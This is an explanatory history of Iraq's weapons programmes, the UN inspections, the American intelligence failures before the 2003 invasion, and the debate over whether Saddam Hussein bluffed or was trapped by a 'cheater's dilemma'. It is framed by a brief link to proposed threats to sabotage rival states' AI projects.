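# The 2003 invasion of Iraq, its missing weapons, and threats against AI projects

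## Iraq's weapons programmes and the road to war, 1991 to 2003

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. The American and British governments had said that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme (all three kinds of weapon are known as weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). Searchers found no stockpiles, and Iraq had ended the programmes years earlier. The case matters again because, since 2025, some strategists have proposed that states threaten to sabotage a rival's artificial intelligence project if it comes close to a decisive lead, an arrangement that proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that made such a threat would have to judge a programme that its rival was probably hiding. American intelligence agencies spent more than a decade judging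 Iraq's programmes, which they underestimated before 1991, and by 2002 they had concluded that Iraq held weapons that did not exist.

### The programmes before 1991

Iraq got its first research reactor from the Soviet Union in 1959, but the work turned towards a bomb only after Saddam took power in 1979. Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* uses the regime's captured records and other historians' work to trace what followed. Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, so Saddam committed more resources to the programme and hid it. In January 1986 Iraqi scientists separated uranium isotopes, the hard step in making bomb fuel. After Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in six months. In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the Gulf War, which wrecked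 the nuclear plants before the effort could succeed.

Iraq had also used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the war of 1980 to 1988 and against its own Kurdish villages. Its biological programme was better hidden. By 1991 it had produced about 30,000 litres of agent, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

American agencies missed most of this. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reviewed the record in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005). In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the war they learned that it had been far closer. They estimated that it had produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, about a thirtieth of the true figure. Both were false negatives, meaning that the observer misses a danger that is present. The commission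 found that the nuclear surprise influenced American judgements of Iraq for years afterwards.

Saddam believed that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the coalition from marching on to Baghdad in 1991. This would be an example of *deterrence*, which means discouraging an opponent from acting by making it fear the consequences. But the coalition's declared goal had been to free Kuwait, so the weapons may not have been the reason it stopped.

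### Disarmament in secret

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, for destruction "under international supervision". It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and declare what it held within fifteen days. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). To press Iraq to comply, the Council kept a ban on its exports, chiefly oil, which under paragraph 22 would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had met these terms.

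*Compellence* means using threats or pain to make an opponent do something, whereas deterrence aims only to stop an opponent from doing something. The sanctions on Iraq are a clear example of compellence, since they were to continue until Saddam disarmed.

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, covered some chemical weapons and 53 missiles. Iraq stated that it had no biological weapons programme. Saddam had taken Kamil's advice to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. That summer Iraq destroyed most of what it had left out, as well as many of the records. The destruction broke Resolution 687 because no inspectors supervised it. In March 1992, according to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq admitted to 89 more missiles and further chemical weapons, and revealed that it had already destroyed most of them.

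Iraq had largely disarmed by the end of 1991, in a way that inspectors could not confirm. But it kept Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, behind a cover story about pesticides and protein, and enlarged the plant between 1992 and 1994. The inspectors who suspected a hidden biological programme in those years were right.

In 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than civilian laboratories could use. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme but denied that it had ever loaded agent into weapons. In August Kamil defected to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, admitted that it had loaded biological agent into bombs and warheads, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm that Kamil owned. UNSCOM supervised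 the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996. A CIA review in 2004, which Pauly cites, concluded that large-scale concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, Western agencies took the disclosures as proof of how well Iraq could hide things.

### The end of inspections

UNSCOM then searched for the system Iraq had used for concealment, sending teams to military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraq blocked some of the visits. In August 1998 it announced that it would stop cooperating, and on 31 October it halted all UNSCOM inspections, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. It gave way in mid-November under threat of attack, then reversed itself again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the next day the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Saddam had obstructed the inspectors' work, but they left ahead of the bombing, so it is imprecise to write,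 as Pauly and many others do, that he "kicked out" the inspectors.

A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, with France, Russia and China abstaining, as the Washington Institute notes. Iraq did not let it in. For almost four years no UN weapons inspector searched the country for hidden arms, and the agencies lost their best source.

### Claims and denials, 2002 to 2003

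The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what the American government was willing to tolerate. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who later wrote the official American account of Iraq's weapons, the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), thought Saddam might well have stayed in power without the attacks.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq, a joint written judgement. *WMD in Iraq* (Cirincione, Mathews and Perkovich, 2004) reprints its main points. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also believed that *reconstitution* of the nuclear programme (restarting a weapons programme that had been stopped or lost) was under way, and had begun in about December 1998, when the inspectors left. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction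 Programs* (2002), a public CIA paper issued the same month as the NIE, stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. President George W. Bush said on 7 October that Iraq "possesses and produces" them. The British government had made the same claim in a dossier that September.

Iraq officially denied having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On 19 September its foreign minister delivered a letter to the United Nations in which Saddam declared the country clear of them, and in his October speech Bush complained that the regime denied the weapons' existence. Saddam may have hinted otherwise to his neighbours or his generals, but the official claim that Iraq had these weapons came from Washington and London.

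In November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which called for the "full and verified completion" of Iraq's disarmament, and UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq. Iraq's declaration in December contained little new. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, nevertheless recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce witnesses for his teams. The inspectors found one clear breach, the Al Samud II missile, which exceeded the permitted range by some thirty kilometres, and in early March Iraq began to destroy its stock on UN orders. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam forty-eight hours to leave the country, and the invasion began when the ultimatum ran out.

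Bush's national security strategy of September 2002 had described such action as pre-emption. In ordinary usage, a *pre-emptive attack* responds to one that the attacker believes is imminent. In the NIE, for example, the agencies thought that Saddam might use chemical or biological weapons first, against American forces in the region, to disrupt their preparations for war. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, and the invasion of 2003 fits that description. The agencies judged that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained bomb fuel abroad. Bush answered that terrorists give no visible warning and that Iraq could have a bomb in under a year if it bought or stole uranium. Cirincione and colleagues accept the point about warning, but object that the strategy did not replace imminence with a new standard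 and so gave preventive war the more respectable name of pre-emption.

### What the searchers found

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), an American-led team, searched the country after the invasion. David Kay led it until he resigned in January 2004, and his successor, Duelfer, published the final report on 30 September, according to the Acronym Institute. The table lists the claims in the NIE, the ISG's key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*, and the commission's comparison of the two.

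| Weapon type | What the NIE claimed, October 2002 | What the ISG found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was reconstituting its programme and would probably have a weapon this decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. | Saddam ended the programme in 1991. No evidence of a concerted effort to restart it, and the ability to do so decayed over time. |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it new. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. No credible sign of later production; only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. |
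| Biological | All key parts of the programme were active, and most were larger than before the Gulf War. Mobile plants could match Iraq's entire pre-war output within three to six months. | Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and gave up the programme in the mid-1990s. No mobile plants; two suspect trailers made hydrogen. |
| Drones | Iraq was developing small drones, probably to deliver biological agent, which could threaten the United States if brought close enough. Air Force intelligence doubted the purpose. | Iraq built them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. No evidence that it meant them for biological or chemical attack. |
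| Missiles | Iraq was deploying missiles that flew beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and it was hiding up to a few dozen older Scud-type missiles. | **Right** on the range limit. Wrong on the Scuds, which Iraq had used up or destroyed by the end of 1991. |

The agencies correctly judged that Iraq was breaking the rules on missiles, though the missiles flew less far than they had estimated. Unlike the other weapons, short-range missiles were allowed by the UN, so outsiders could observe factories and test flights, which helps to explain why the agencies detected the breach. The ISG also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of which had reached production.

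The phrase "weapons programme" covers both a state's *capability*, meaning what it can do now or could do within a stated time using what it has, and its *intent*, meaning what it wants to do, whether or not it can. In 2003 Iraq had no usable chemical arsenal, but the ISG judged that it could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. The ISG also concluded that Saddam still wanted the forbidden weapons. He aimed to end sanctions first while preserving the ability to rebuild, and to restore Iraq's WMD afterwards, chiefly because of Iran. He gave priority to missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and hoped to develop a nuclear capability step by step.

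By this account, sanctions held Saddam back, but they were weakening. Iraq had taken in more than $11 billion outside the UN's controls since the early 1990s, and by 2000 or 2001 Saddam had blunted many of the sanctions' effects. Supporters of the war can see a real long-term danger here. Cirincione and colleagues, who opposed the war, agreed that the programmes were a long-term threat that nobody could ignore, but denied that they were an immediate one.

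The evidence about Saddam's intentions is weaker than the evidence about stockpiles. The ISG found no written plan for reviving the weapons and no group of officials charged with planning it. It relied on interviews with captured officials, many of them worried about prosecution, who had inferred Saddam's wishes from what the ISG calls "infrequent, but firm, verbal comments". Duelfer defended the inference on the ground that Saddam ruled by implicit guidance, so the lack of documents was not evidence either way. That is a fair account of how the regime worked, but it also means that a lack of documents could never count against the conclusion. Several senior Iraqis, some from Saddam's inner circle, did tell the ISG that they expected him to restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. It is reasonable to believe that he wanted to keep the option, but nobody knows when he would have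 used it or how far he would have got.

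## Whether Saddam Hussein bluffed about his weapons

Saddam kept UN inspectors out of Iraq from the end of 1998 until late 2002, although he had no stockpiles for them to find. After the invasion, a popular explanation was that he had been bluffing because he wanted Iran to go on believing that he had chemical and biological weapons. People may mean several things by this, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

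A *bluff* is a false signal that one has a weapon. Good evidence that Saddam bluffed would be an order to spread rumours of hidden stocks, or a private remark that the Iranians must go on believing in them. *Strategic ambiguity* means deliberately leaving others unsure whether one has the weapon. To establish it, a historian needs evidence that Saddam chose to withhold proof because the doubt was useful. Refusing inspections proves little by itself, since governments turn inspectors away for many reasons.

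*Concealment of past cheating* means hiding what one used to have. Iraq left plenty of evidence of it in false declarations and cleaned-up sites. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on uranium centrifuges, had to disguise his own laboratory. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* recounts that this meant tearing the building down to its frame, removing the topsoil and putting up an exact replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. *Obstruction* means blocking inspectors for any other reason, such as pride, a ruler's fear for his safety or anger over sanctions. One would expect it to centre on palaces and security offices, or to follow a diplomatic disappointment.

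A bluffer wants others to overestimate his arsenal, while a state hiding past cheating wants them to underestimate it. Inspectors meet locked gates and missing files in both cases, so the two are easy to confuse. Bluffing and strategic ambiguity can both serve *deterrence by doubt*, which discourages an attack by leaving enemies unsure whether a state has a weapon.

### The case for deterrence by doubt

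Saddam had a strong motive to bluff. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry in the war of the 1980s, and that his missile strikes on Tehran had forced Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, to accept a ceasefire. The Iraq Survey Group put Iraq's losses in that war at about 375,000 casualties. By the end of 1991 Iraq had lost its nuclear plants and most of its forbidden weapons, while Saddam thought Iran was still trying to get nuclear weapons. As early as 1990, the Iraqi army had warned in an assessment that Iran might buy a reactor from Hungary or Romania (Cigar 2011, *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision*).

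Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* also gave Iran as the chief reason Saddam wanted to restore his weapons, but wanting weapons is different from pretending to have them. Duelfer went further in 2005. According to the Butler Eagle's *Saddam saw Iran as threat to Iraq*, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, that Saddam knew what others believed about Iran's weapons and "created a certain ambiguity" about his own. Duelfer gave pride as a second reason, since the inspectors were searching the regime's most secret places. Hans Blix already believed in 2003 that Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons years earlier but had kept up the appearance of having them to deter an attack.

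The best single piece of evidence comes from the Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study of the war as Saddam's government saw it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, did the study for the US military, using interviews, oral histories and captured documents. Kevin Woods and colleagues reported in 2006 that Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but turned down a proposal to "remove all doubts to the contrary", fearing that this would embolden his enemies (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström, 2008, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*).

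If the report is accurate, it is very strong evidence of strategic ambiguity, because Saddam knew the truth and refused a proposal to make it plain, since the doubt protected him. The project relied on both recordings and the recollections of captured officials. A recording of the meeting would nearly settle the matter, but an official's recollection would be much weaker evidence. Even taken at face value, the account shows Saddam leaving a doubt in place, and nobody in it suggests creating a false impression.

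### What Saddam told the FBI

Most popular accounts of the bluff rely on what Saddam said in captivity. FBI agents questioned him between February and June 2004, in twenty formal interviews and at least five of what they called casual conversations. George Piro, one of the bureau's few Arabic speakers, led most of them. The National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009) made the records public. They are the agents' summaries, with a few quoted phrases, although newspapers called them transcripts.

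The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) reported that Saddam had encouraged the perception that Iraq had the weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran. The National Security Archive (2013) made a stronger claim, that Saddam told the FBI he had lied about the weapons "to keep Iran guessing and deterred". The FBI's interview summaries (2004) contain much less than that.

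On 13 February the agents asked about Resolution 687, the ceasefire terms of 1991. Saddam answered, "We destroyed them. We told you, with documents. That's it." He conceded that destroying some weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When an agent asked why Iraq had restricted the inspectors, he replied, "By God, if I had such weapons, I would have used them" against the United States. He also asked whether Americans would let Iraqis search the White House. These answers are more consistent with wounded pride than with a bluff.

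On 13 May Saddam again denied having any WMD. Piro brought up a speech of June 2000 in which, as Piro described it, Saddam had declared that Iraq would not disarm until the region did. Piro told him that people could take this as an admission that Iraq had the weapons. Saddam said he had meant that the whole region should disarm. Piro objected that the speech did not come across that way, and Saddam asked for a copy so that he could clarify it.

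Piro returned to the speech on 11 June. He remarked that Saddam evidently wrote his own speeches, and from the heart, and asked what this one had meant. Saddam now said that it had two purposes. He had believed that Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran", and he had also wanted to show that Iraq had complied with the UN by destroying its weapons. These aims conflict, because if Iran had believed that Iraq had complied, it would have had no Iraqi chemical weapons to fear.

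In the same conversation Saddam explained why he had kept the inspectors out after 1998. His main reason was the threat from Iran, and he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States might do. He thought the inspectors "would have directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage". He used his own arm as an example, saying that a blow to the elbow or wrist would disable it but a blow to the forearm would not. Iraq was certainly weaker without chemical weapons, so he may also have meant that he wanted to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's WMD. But his example is about targets, and even a state that didn't want to deter enemies by keeping them unsure about its weapons could refuse inspectors to stop them compiling a list of places to bomb.

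These statements have other weaknesses as evidence. Saddam made them more than a year after losing the war. He did not explain the speech by the need to look strong until Piro raised it a second time, and Piro had told him in May how outsiders read it. Duelfer had warned in his report that Saddam had no incentive to talk except to shape his legacy, and would very likely contradict himself. Saddam might well have preferred to be remembered for outwitting Iran than for losing his country over weapons he did not have.

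Duelfer recalled in his memoir that Piro had come to him "beaming" in June 2004 because Saddam had clearly stated that he aimed to restore his WMD. *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009), a post by the blogger emptywheel that is hostile to the war, compares this with the FBI summary, in which Piro asked how Iraq would have dealt with Iran once sanctions ended. Saddam said he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. Piro replied that such an agreement would have taken time, and suggested that Iraq "would have needed to reconstitute its own weapons program". Saddam answered that Iraq would have "done what was necessary". The blogger's charge of leading the witness is fair here. Saddam did not reject the suggestion, and several of his officials expected him to rebuild the weapons, but the statement Duelfer remembered as clear came mostly from Piro.

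### When doubt deters and when it provokes

A ruler in Saddam's position could have had sensible reasons to leave his enemies guessing about his weapons. Baliga and Sjöström modelled this choice mathematically. Country B is small and begins without advanced weapons. It can invest in developing them, but the attempt may fail, and only B learns the result. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Country A is a great power and must decide whether to attack. B does not know whether A is a dove, which would rather not attack, a hawk, which attacks whatever B has, or an opportunist, which attacks if B is likely to be defenceless.

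Let *a* be what A gains by attacking, *c* the extra cost of the attack if B turns out to be armed, and *d* the harm A expects if it leaves an armed B alone. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B is armed. An attack is worth *a* − *pc* to A on average, and holding back is worth −*pd*, so A attacks only if *a* is greater than *p*(*c* − *d*).

Suppose that *c* is 12 and *d* is 2. If A knows that B is unarmed, *p* is zero and any gain justifies an attack. If A thinks B is as likely to be armed as not, it needs a gain of more than 5. A's uncertainty therefore protects B even if B has no weapons.

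Inspections take that protection away. If B must always admit inspectors, every opportunist will attack it while it is unarmed, so B has a strong reason to build weapons. If B can refuse, it has less reason to build them, because refusing is a cheap substitute for an arsenal. For some values of the costs and probabilities, both countries are better off without inspections, contrary to the usual view. This arrangement requires armed states to sometimes conceal their weapons too, since otherwise any state that refused inspectors would reveal that it was unarmed. In the model, armed states have a reason to do so because B may be what the economists call a "crazy" type, which might share its weapons with terrorists, and A could take an open display of weapons as a sign of this and attack.

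Doubt does not protect against a hawk, or against an opportunist who expects to gain enough from an attack to take the chance. It can also fail if A starts out very afraid of B, which Baliga and Sjöström rule out in their main case. If *d* is 20 instead of 2, with *c* still at 12 and the odds still even, *p*(*c* − *d*) becomes −4, and A will attack even if attacking an unarmed B would leave it 3 worse off. Each increase in *p* raises the loss A will accept, so uncertainty now encourages A to attack instead of deterring it.

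Iran, which Saddam wanted to deter, might attack if it thought him weak, while the United States might attack if it thought he was growing strong. After September 2001, American leaders saw much more danger in leaving a hostile state with weapons that terrorists might obtain. Baliga and Sjöström's model has only one opponent, but *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, covers a state facing two such rivals. Whether ambiguity makes sense in that situation depends on how hawkish the rivals are and how accurate their intelligence is. A state can hardly send each rival a different public signal, so when Saddam refused inspectors, Tehran and Washington saw the same refusal.

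Saddam did try, to some extent, to speak to Washington privately. According to Duelfer's report, senior Iraqis proposed a dialogue in the 1990s through intermediaries, one of whom was Duelfer himself. They hinted that Iraq might give up its WMD programmes or ambitions in return for a security relationship with the United States. American protection against Iran would have removed the need to keep Iran unsure about his weapons, and Saddam told Piro he would have sought it.

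Saddam may also have thought the risk of an American attack was tolerable. He told Piro that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike like the one in 1998. According to the Washington Institute, Iraqi officers said after the war that he had expected only a short punitive air campaign in 2003. Duelfer thought Saddam had misjudged how far American attitudes had changed since September 2001.

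### Evidence from before the war

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes. They are better evidence of his motives than the FBI notes because he was not speaking to an interrogator or, apparently, for posterity. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given his enemies "everything", meaning missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, without getting even a piece of bread in return. This was not quite true, since Iraq was still hiding its biological weapons plant. But he was thinking about what he could get for disarming, which would be strange if he hoped the world would not notice.

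After Hussein Kamil's defection in August 1995, orders went out to "release information to the UN without restrictions". In 1998, shortly before Iraq broke with the inspectors, Saddam worried that his colleagues might suspect him of hiding something. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them, according to the transcript that Pauly quotes. He complained about sanctions, saying that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands and that the last five per cent might take another ten years without any result. He had told advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Tariq Aziz, his deputy prime minister, later gave much the same reason for refusing to let the inspectors return.

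This doesn't rule out that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing, and the "one screw" remark is consistent with the Iraqi Perspectives Project's account. But it is enough to explain the 1998 break without Iran. Inspectors had also worked in Iraq for more than seven years by then, and Iraq had accepted long-term monitoring of its factories in 1993. If the danger of exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran had been decisive, it is hard to see why Saddam let the inspectors stay so long.

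The official denials are also a problem for the theory, because Iraq needed the UN to believe them if sanctions were to end. A defender can answer that hardly anyone believed the denials, so Saddam could deny having weapons and still benefit from the suspicion that he had them. That is possible, but it treats every denial as part of the plan. The June 2000 speech is better evidence for the theory because Saddam chose to make it and it suggested that he still had something to give up. Cigar describes the regime's public statements on nuclear weapons as "studiously opaque", which at least fits a preference for ambiguity.

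In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, Saddam readmitted the inspectors, and his officials hurried to help them. He later told Piro that he had feared Iran more than American reprisals. This can be reconciled with his decision to readmit the inspectors, since a few days of bombing are much less dangerous to a ruler than an invasion. If he had been deliberately keeping others in doubt about his weapons, he stopped under pressure. Pauly argues that Iraq defied demands when it expected punishment whatever it did, but he concedes that this does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in.

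In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, published in 2025, Pauly considers the claim that Saddam pretended to have weapons to deter Iran, Israel or rebels at home. "I find no new evidence for this explanation," he writes. He thinks the evidence plainly shows that Iraq did not want to admit the extent of its past programmes to the governments punishing it. This does not prove the explanation false, because Pauly was studying how Iraq responded to outside pressure, and discussions of how to frighten Iran may have taken place in other meetings or off tape. Still, he worked through a large part of the captured record.

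Other explanations can explain much of Iraq's conduct without reference to Iran. Pauly proposes an *assurance dilemma*, in which making a threat more credible also weakens the promise to spare a target that complies. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer points to a *cheater's dilemma*, in which a state faces punishment whether it admits past cheating or denies it. A third explanation is that inspectors looking for secrets kept running into the organisations that protected Saddam's life.

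The record does not support the claim that Saddam bluffed, meaning that he set out to convince anyone he had weapons he lacked. The closest evidence is a speech in June 2000, which he explained in two different ways to an interrogator who had suggested a meaning. Between 1991 and 1995 he indisputably concealed past cheating. It is plausible that he was deliberately ambiguous after 1998. By then he had decided that no amount of openness would end the sanctions, so he had little to lose by leaving the question unsettled, and he would benefit if the doubt made Iran hesitate. Deterring Iran was therefore probably a side benefit of a refusal he had other reasons for, and perhaps one of several reasons he kept it up. By the winter of 2002 he was trying to remove the doubt, but the Americans did not believe him.

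## Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

American officials disbelieved Saddam in 2002 partly because of choices his government had made eleven years earlier. In the spring of 1991 his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, met the scientists who ran Iraq's weapons programmes to decide what to declare to the United Nations. The scientists advised him to admit everything, because the programmes employed thousands of people in large plants and the inspectors would have the right to go anywhere. Kamil considered options ranging from full cooperation to none, and decided that Iraq should admit only what outsiders already knew. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described the discussion in an Oxford lecture that drew on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors.

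Kamil's plan began to fail within weeks. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up cover stories for so many sites, and in some places staff were driving documents out of the back as the inspectors arrived. That summer David Kay, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, and his team photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis the excuse that perhaps they had read the resolution differently and had not realised they must declare the equipment. They told him that Iraq had no such programme, but admitted a few days later that it did.

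In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting mainly to preserve its options for the future, and much less because it feared revealing past offences. This was sensible at the time. Obeidi, the centrifuge scientist, recalled that Saddam had ordered the work to resume straight after the war. Two scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that as late as 1993 Kamil had told a large audience of weapons scientists that the programmes would restart once the inspectors left. But by 1993 Obeidi had concluded that the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure, since the inspectors had stripped Iraq of its machinery for making a bomb. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the CIA never seriously revisited its judgement, although UN inspectors had told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting.

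### Weapons that nobody saw destroyed

By mid-1991 the inspectors were much more thorough than Saddam had expected, and Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that it had not declared. Declaring them would confirm that its first declaration was false, but the inspectors might find them if Iraq kept them. In July Saddam ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraqi units burned some, blew up others and dumped chemicals in the ground, and they failed to document what they had done. Several officials later said independently that Iraq had kept the destruction secret because they feared that revealing weapons nobody had suspected would provoke an attack that might end the regime.

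UNSCOM's inspectors tried to establish how many weapons Iraq had once had, subtracted those it had used and those it had destroyed in front of them, and asked Iraq to account for the rest. Suppose a country made 100 warheads, fired 40 and handed over 30. It says that its soldiers blew up the other 30 in the desert, but it has no list, and the inspectors can identify the remains of only 22. Eight warheads remain permanently unaccounted for, although none exists. The country cannot resolve the discrepancy by cooperating further, because it no longer has the evidence it needs.

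Some evidence survived, but Iraq hid it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites a CIA finding that Iraq withheld records of how it had used up and destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles. The records would have helped to show that the propellant was gone, but they would also have shown that Iraq had made its own oxidiser, an ingredient of the propellant, before 1991. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's scientific adviser, later told the Iraq Survey Group that destroying the weapons secretly had hurt Iraq about as badly as invading Kuwait.

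### The cheater's dilemma

A government that has lied may lose more by confessing than by lying again. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued that Iraq's leaders faced this problem from 1991 to 2003, when neither new disclosures nor continued denial was likely to end the sanctions.

In the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM was pressing Iraq about biological weapons, Saddam's advisers argued over whether to admit the programme. Tariq Aziz wanted to. He said France and Russia were willing to ease sanctions but could not defend Iraq while it left so large a gap in its account. Kamil replied that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, and that if it admitted to them, the inspectors would reopen every file and the sanctions would never end. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July to making biological agent but not weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this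 ridiculous, since nobody would make so much agent and put none of it into weapons.

Iraq also had crimes to hide. Its scientists had tested biological agents on political prisoners, and senior officials privately brought up the Nuremberg trials as the fate they wanted to avoid. According to the Iraq Survey Group's final report, usually called the *Duelfer Report*, Iraqi helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Shia rebels in March 1991, while coalition forces were still in the country. Officials chose sarin over mustard gas because mustard lingers and would have been easier to detect. A complete account of Iraq's chemical bombs would have had to include these attacks.

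Even when Saddam wanted to disclose, his officials did not reliably obey. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person who gives an order cannot fully observe or control the people who should carry it out. In 1991 Kamil had said that he would have scientists hide evidence in their homes. By 1996 the government was requiring scientists to sign agreements to hand over any weapons documents in their houses, on pain of execution. Anyone who had obeyed Kamil now held evidence against himself, and had to trust that nobody would punish him for handing it over. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other papers in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. In early 2003 Husam Amin, who was in charge of dealing with the inspectors, spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, and only some of them did. Several of Saddam's senior officials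 did not believe him when he told them that Iraq had no weapons.

Some of this evidence comes from the officials, who have reason to blame confusion rather than deceit. But Braut-Hegghammer also relies on correspondence from before the war, when they were not trying to impress interrogators or historians. Pauly accepts her evidence but argues that she blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, because foreign governments did not recognise openness when Iraq finally offered it.

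### Kamil's defection

Pauly's objection rests largely on what happened after Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. Until then, Iraq's prospects had been improving, and members of the Security Council had begun to discuss sanctions relief. Saddam's government then had to guess what Kamil would tell the inspectors. Within a week, Amin had listed the programmes Kamil knew about and noted which ones Iraq had not declared. Iraq later admitted all the undeclared ones.

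Iraq revealed its hidden weapons documents in a way that looked like another deception. The Special Republican Guard had been hiding them since 1991. Its officers were first ordered to burn them and destroyed about a quarter in nearly two days. Then somebody had the idea of blaming Kamil. A convoy took the remaining boxes to his chicken farm by night, and Iraqi officials invited Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, to see them about an hour before he was due to leave Baghdad. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt on them to suggest they had been there for years. The Iraqis gave several accounts of how they had found the documents, and each soon proved untenable.

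The boxes were evidence both that Iraq had at last given up most of its archive and that it had fooled the inspectors for four years. Western agencies focused on the deception, and their distrust grew when they learned of biological bombs, warheads and spray tanks that nobody had suspected. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (SASS Institute, 2012) quotes a 2006 review in which the CIA conceded that Iraq's statements had become largely truthful by late 1995, and that its own analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed.

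The Gazette, an American newspaper, reports that Kamil told his interviewers he had personally ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile weapons in 1991. He said Saddam had kept only blueprints, computer disks, microfiches and moulds, in the hope of resuming production after sanctions. Yet for years American politicians and journalists cited his defection as proof of vast stockpiles, as the media critics at FAIR complained. *Newsweek* did not publish an account of the interview until 3 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion. Kamil had designed the original deception, so an intelligence agency had good reason to doubt him. But officials who believed him about the hidden programmes needed some reason to ignore his account of the destruction.

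### The inspectors and Saddam's bodyguards

UNSCOM concluded from the documents that the regime's leaders had directed the concealment. Its inspectors therefore began to search places connected with very senior figures, looking more for papers than for weapons. This brought them into conflict with the Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam and his palaces. Kamil and Saddam's son Qusay had used both organisations to hide weapons material, so inspectors who traced the papers would also learn how the president's guards worked.

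Some scholars think that concern for Saddam's security was the main reason Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. Saddam feared for his life. A laboratory tested his food, and even the commander of the Special Republican Guard could not enter a palace without written permission. His officials said he grew more fearful after Kamil, whom he had regarded almost as a son, betrayed him, and again after an attempt to kill his elder son Uday in December 1996. Iraq's intelligence service assumed that all foreigners were spying on Saddam's security or on the military. This suspicion had some basis, as American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect its own intelligence.

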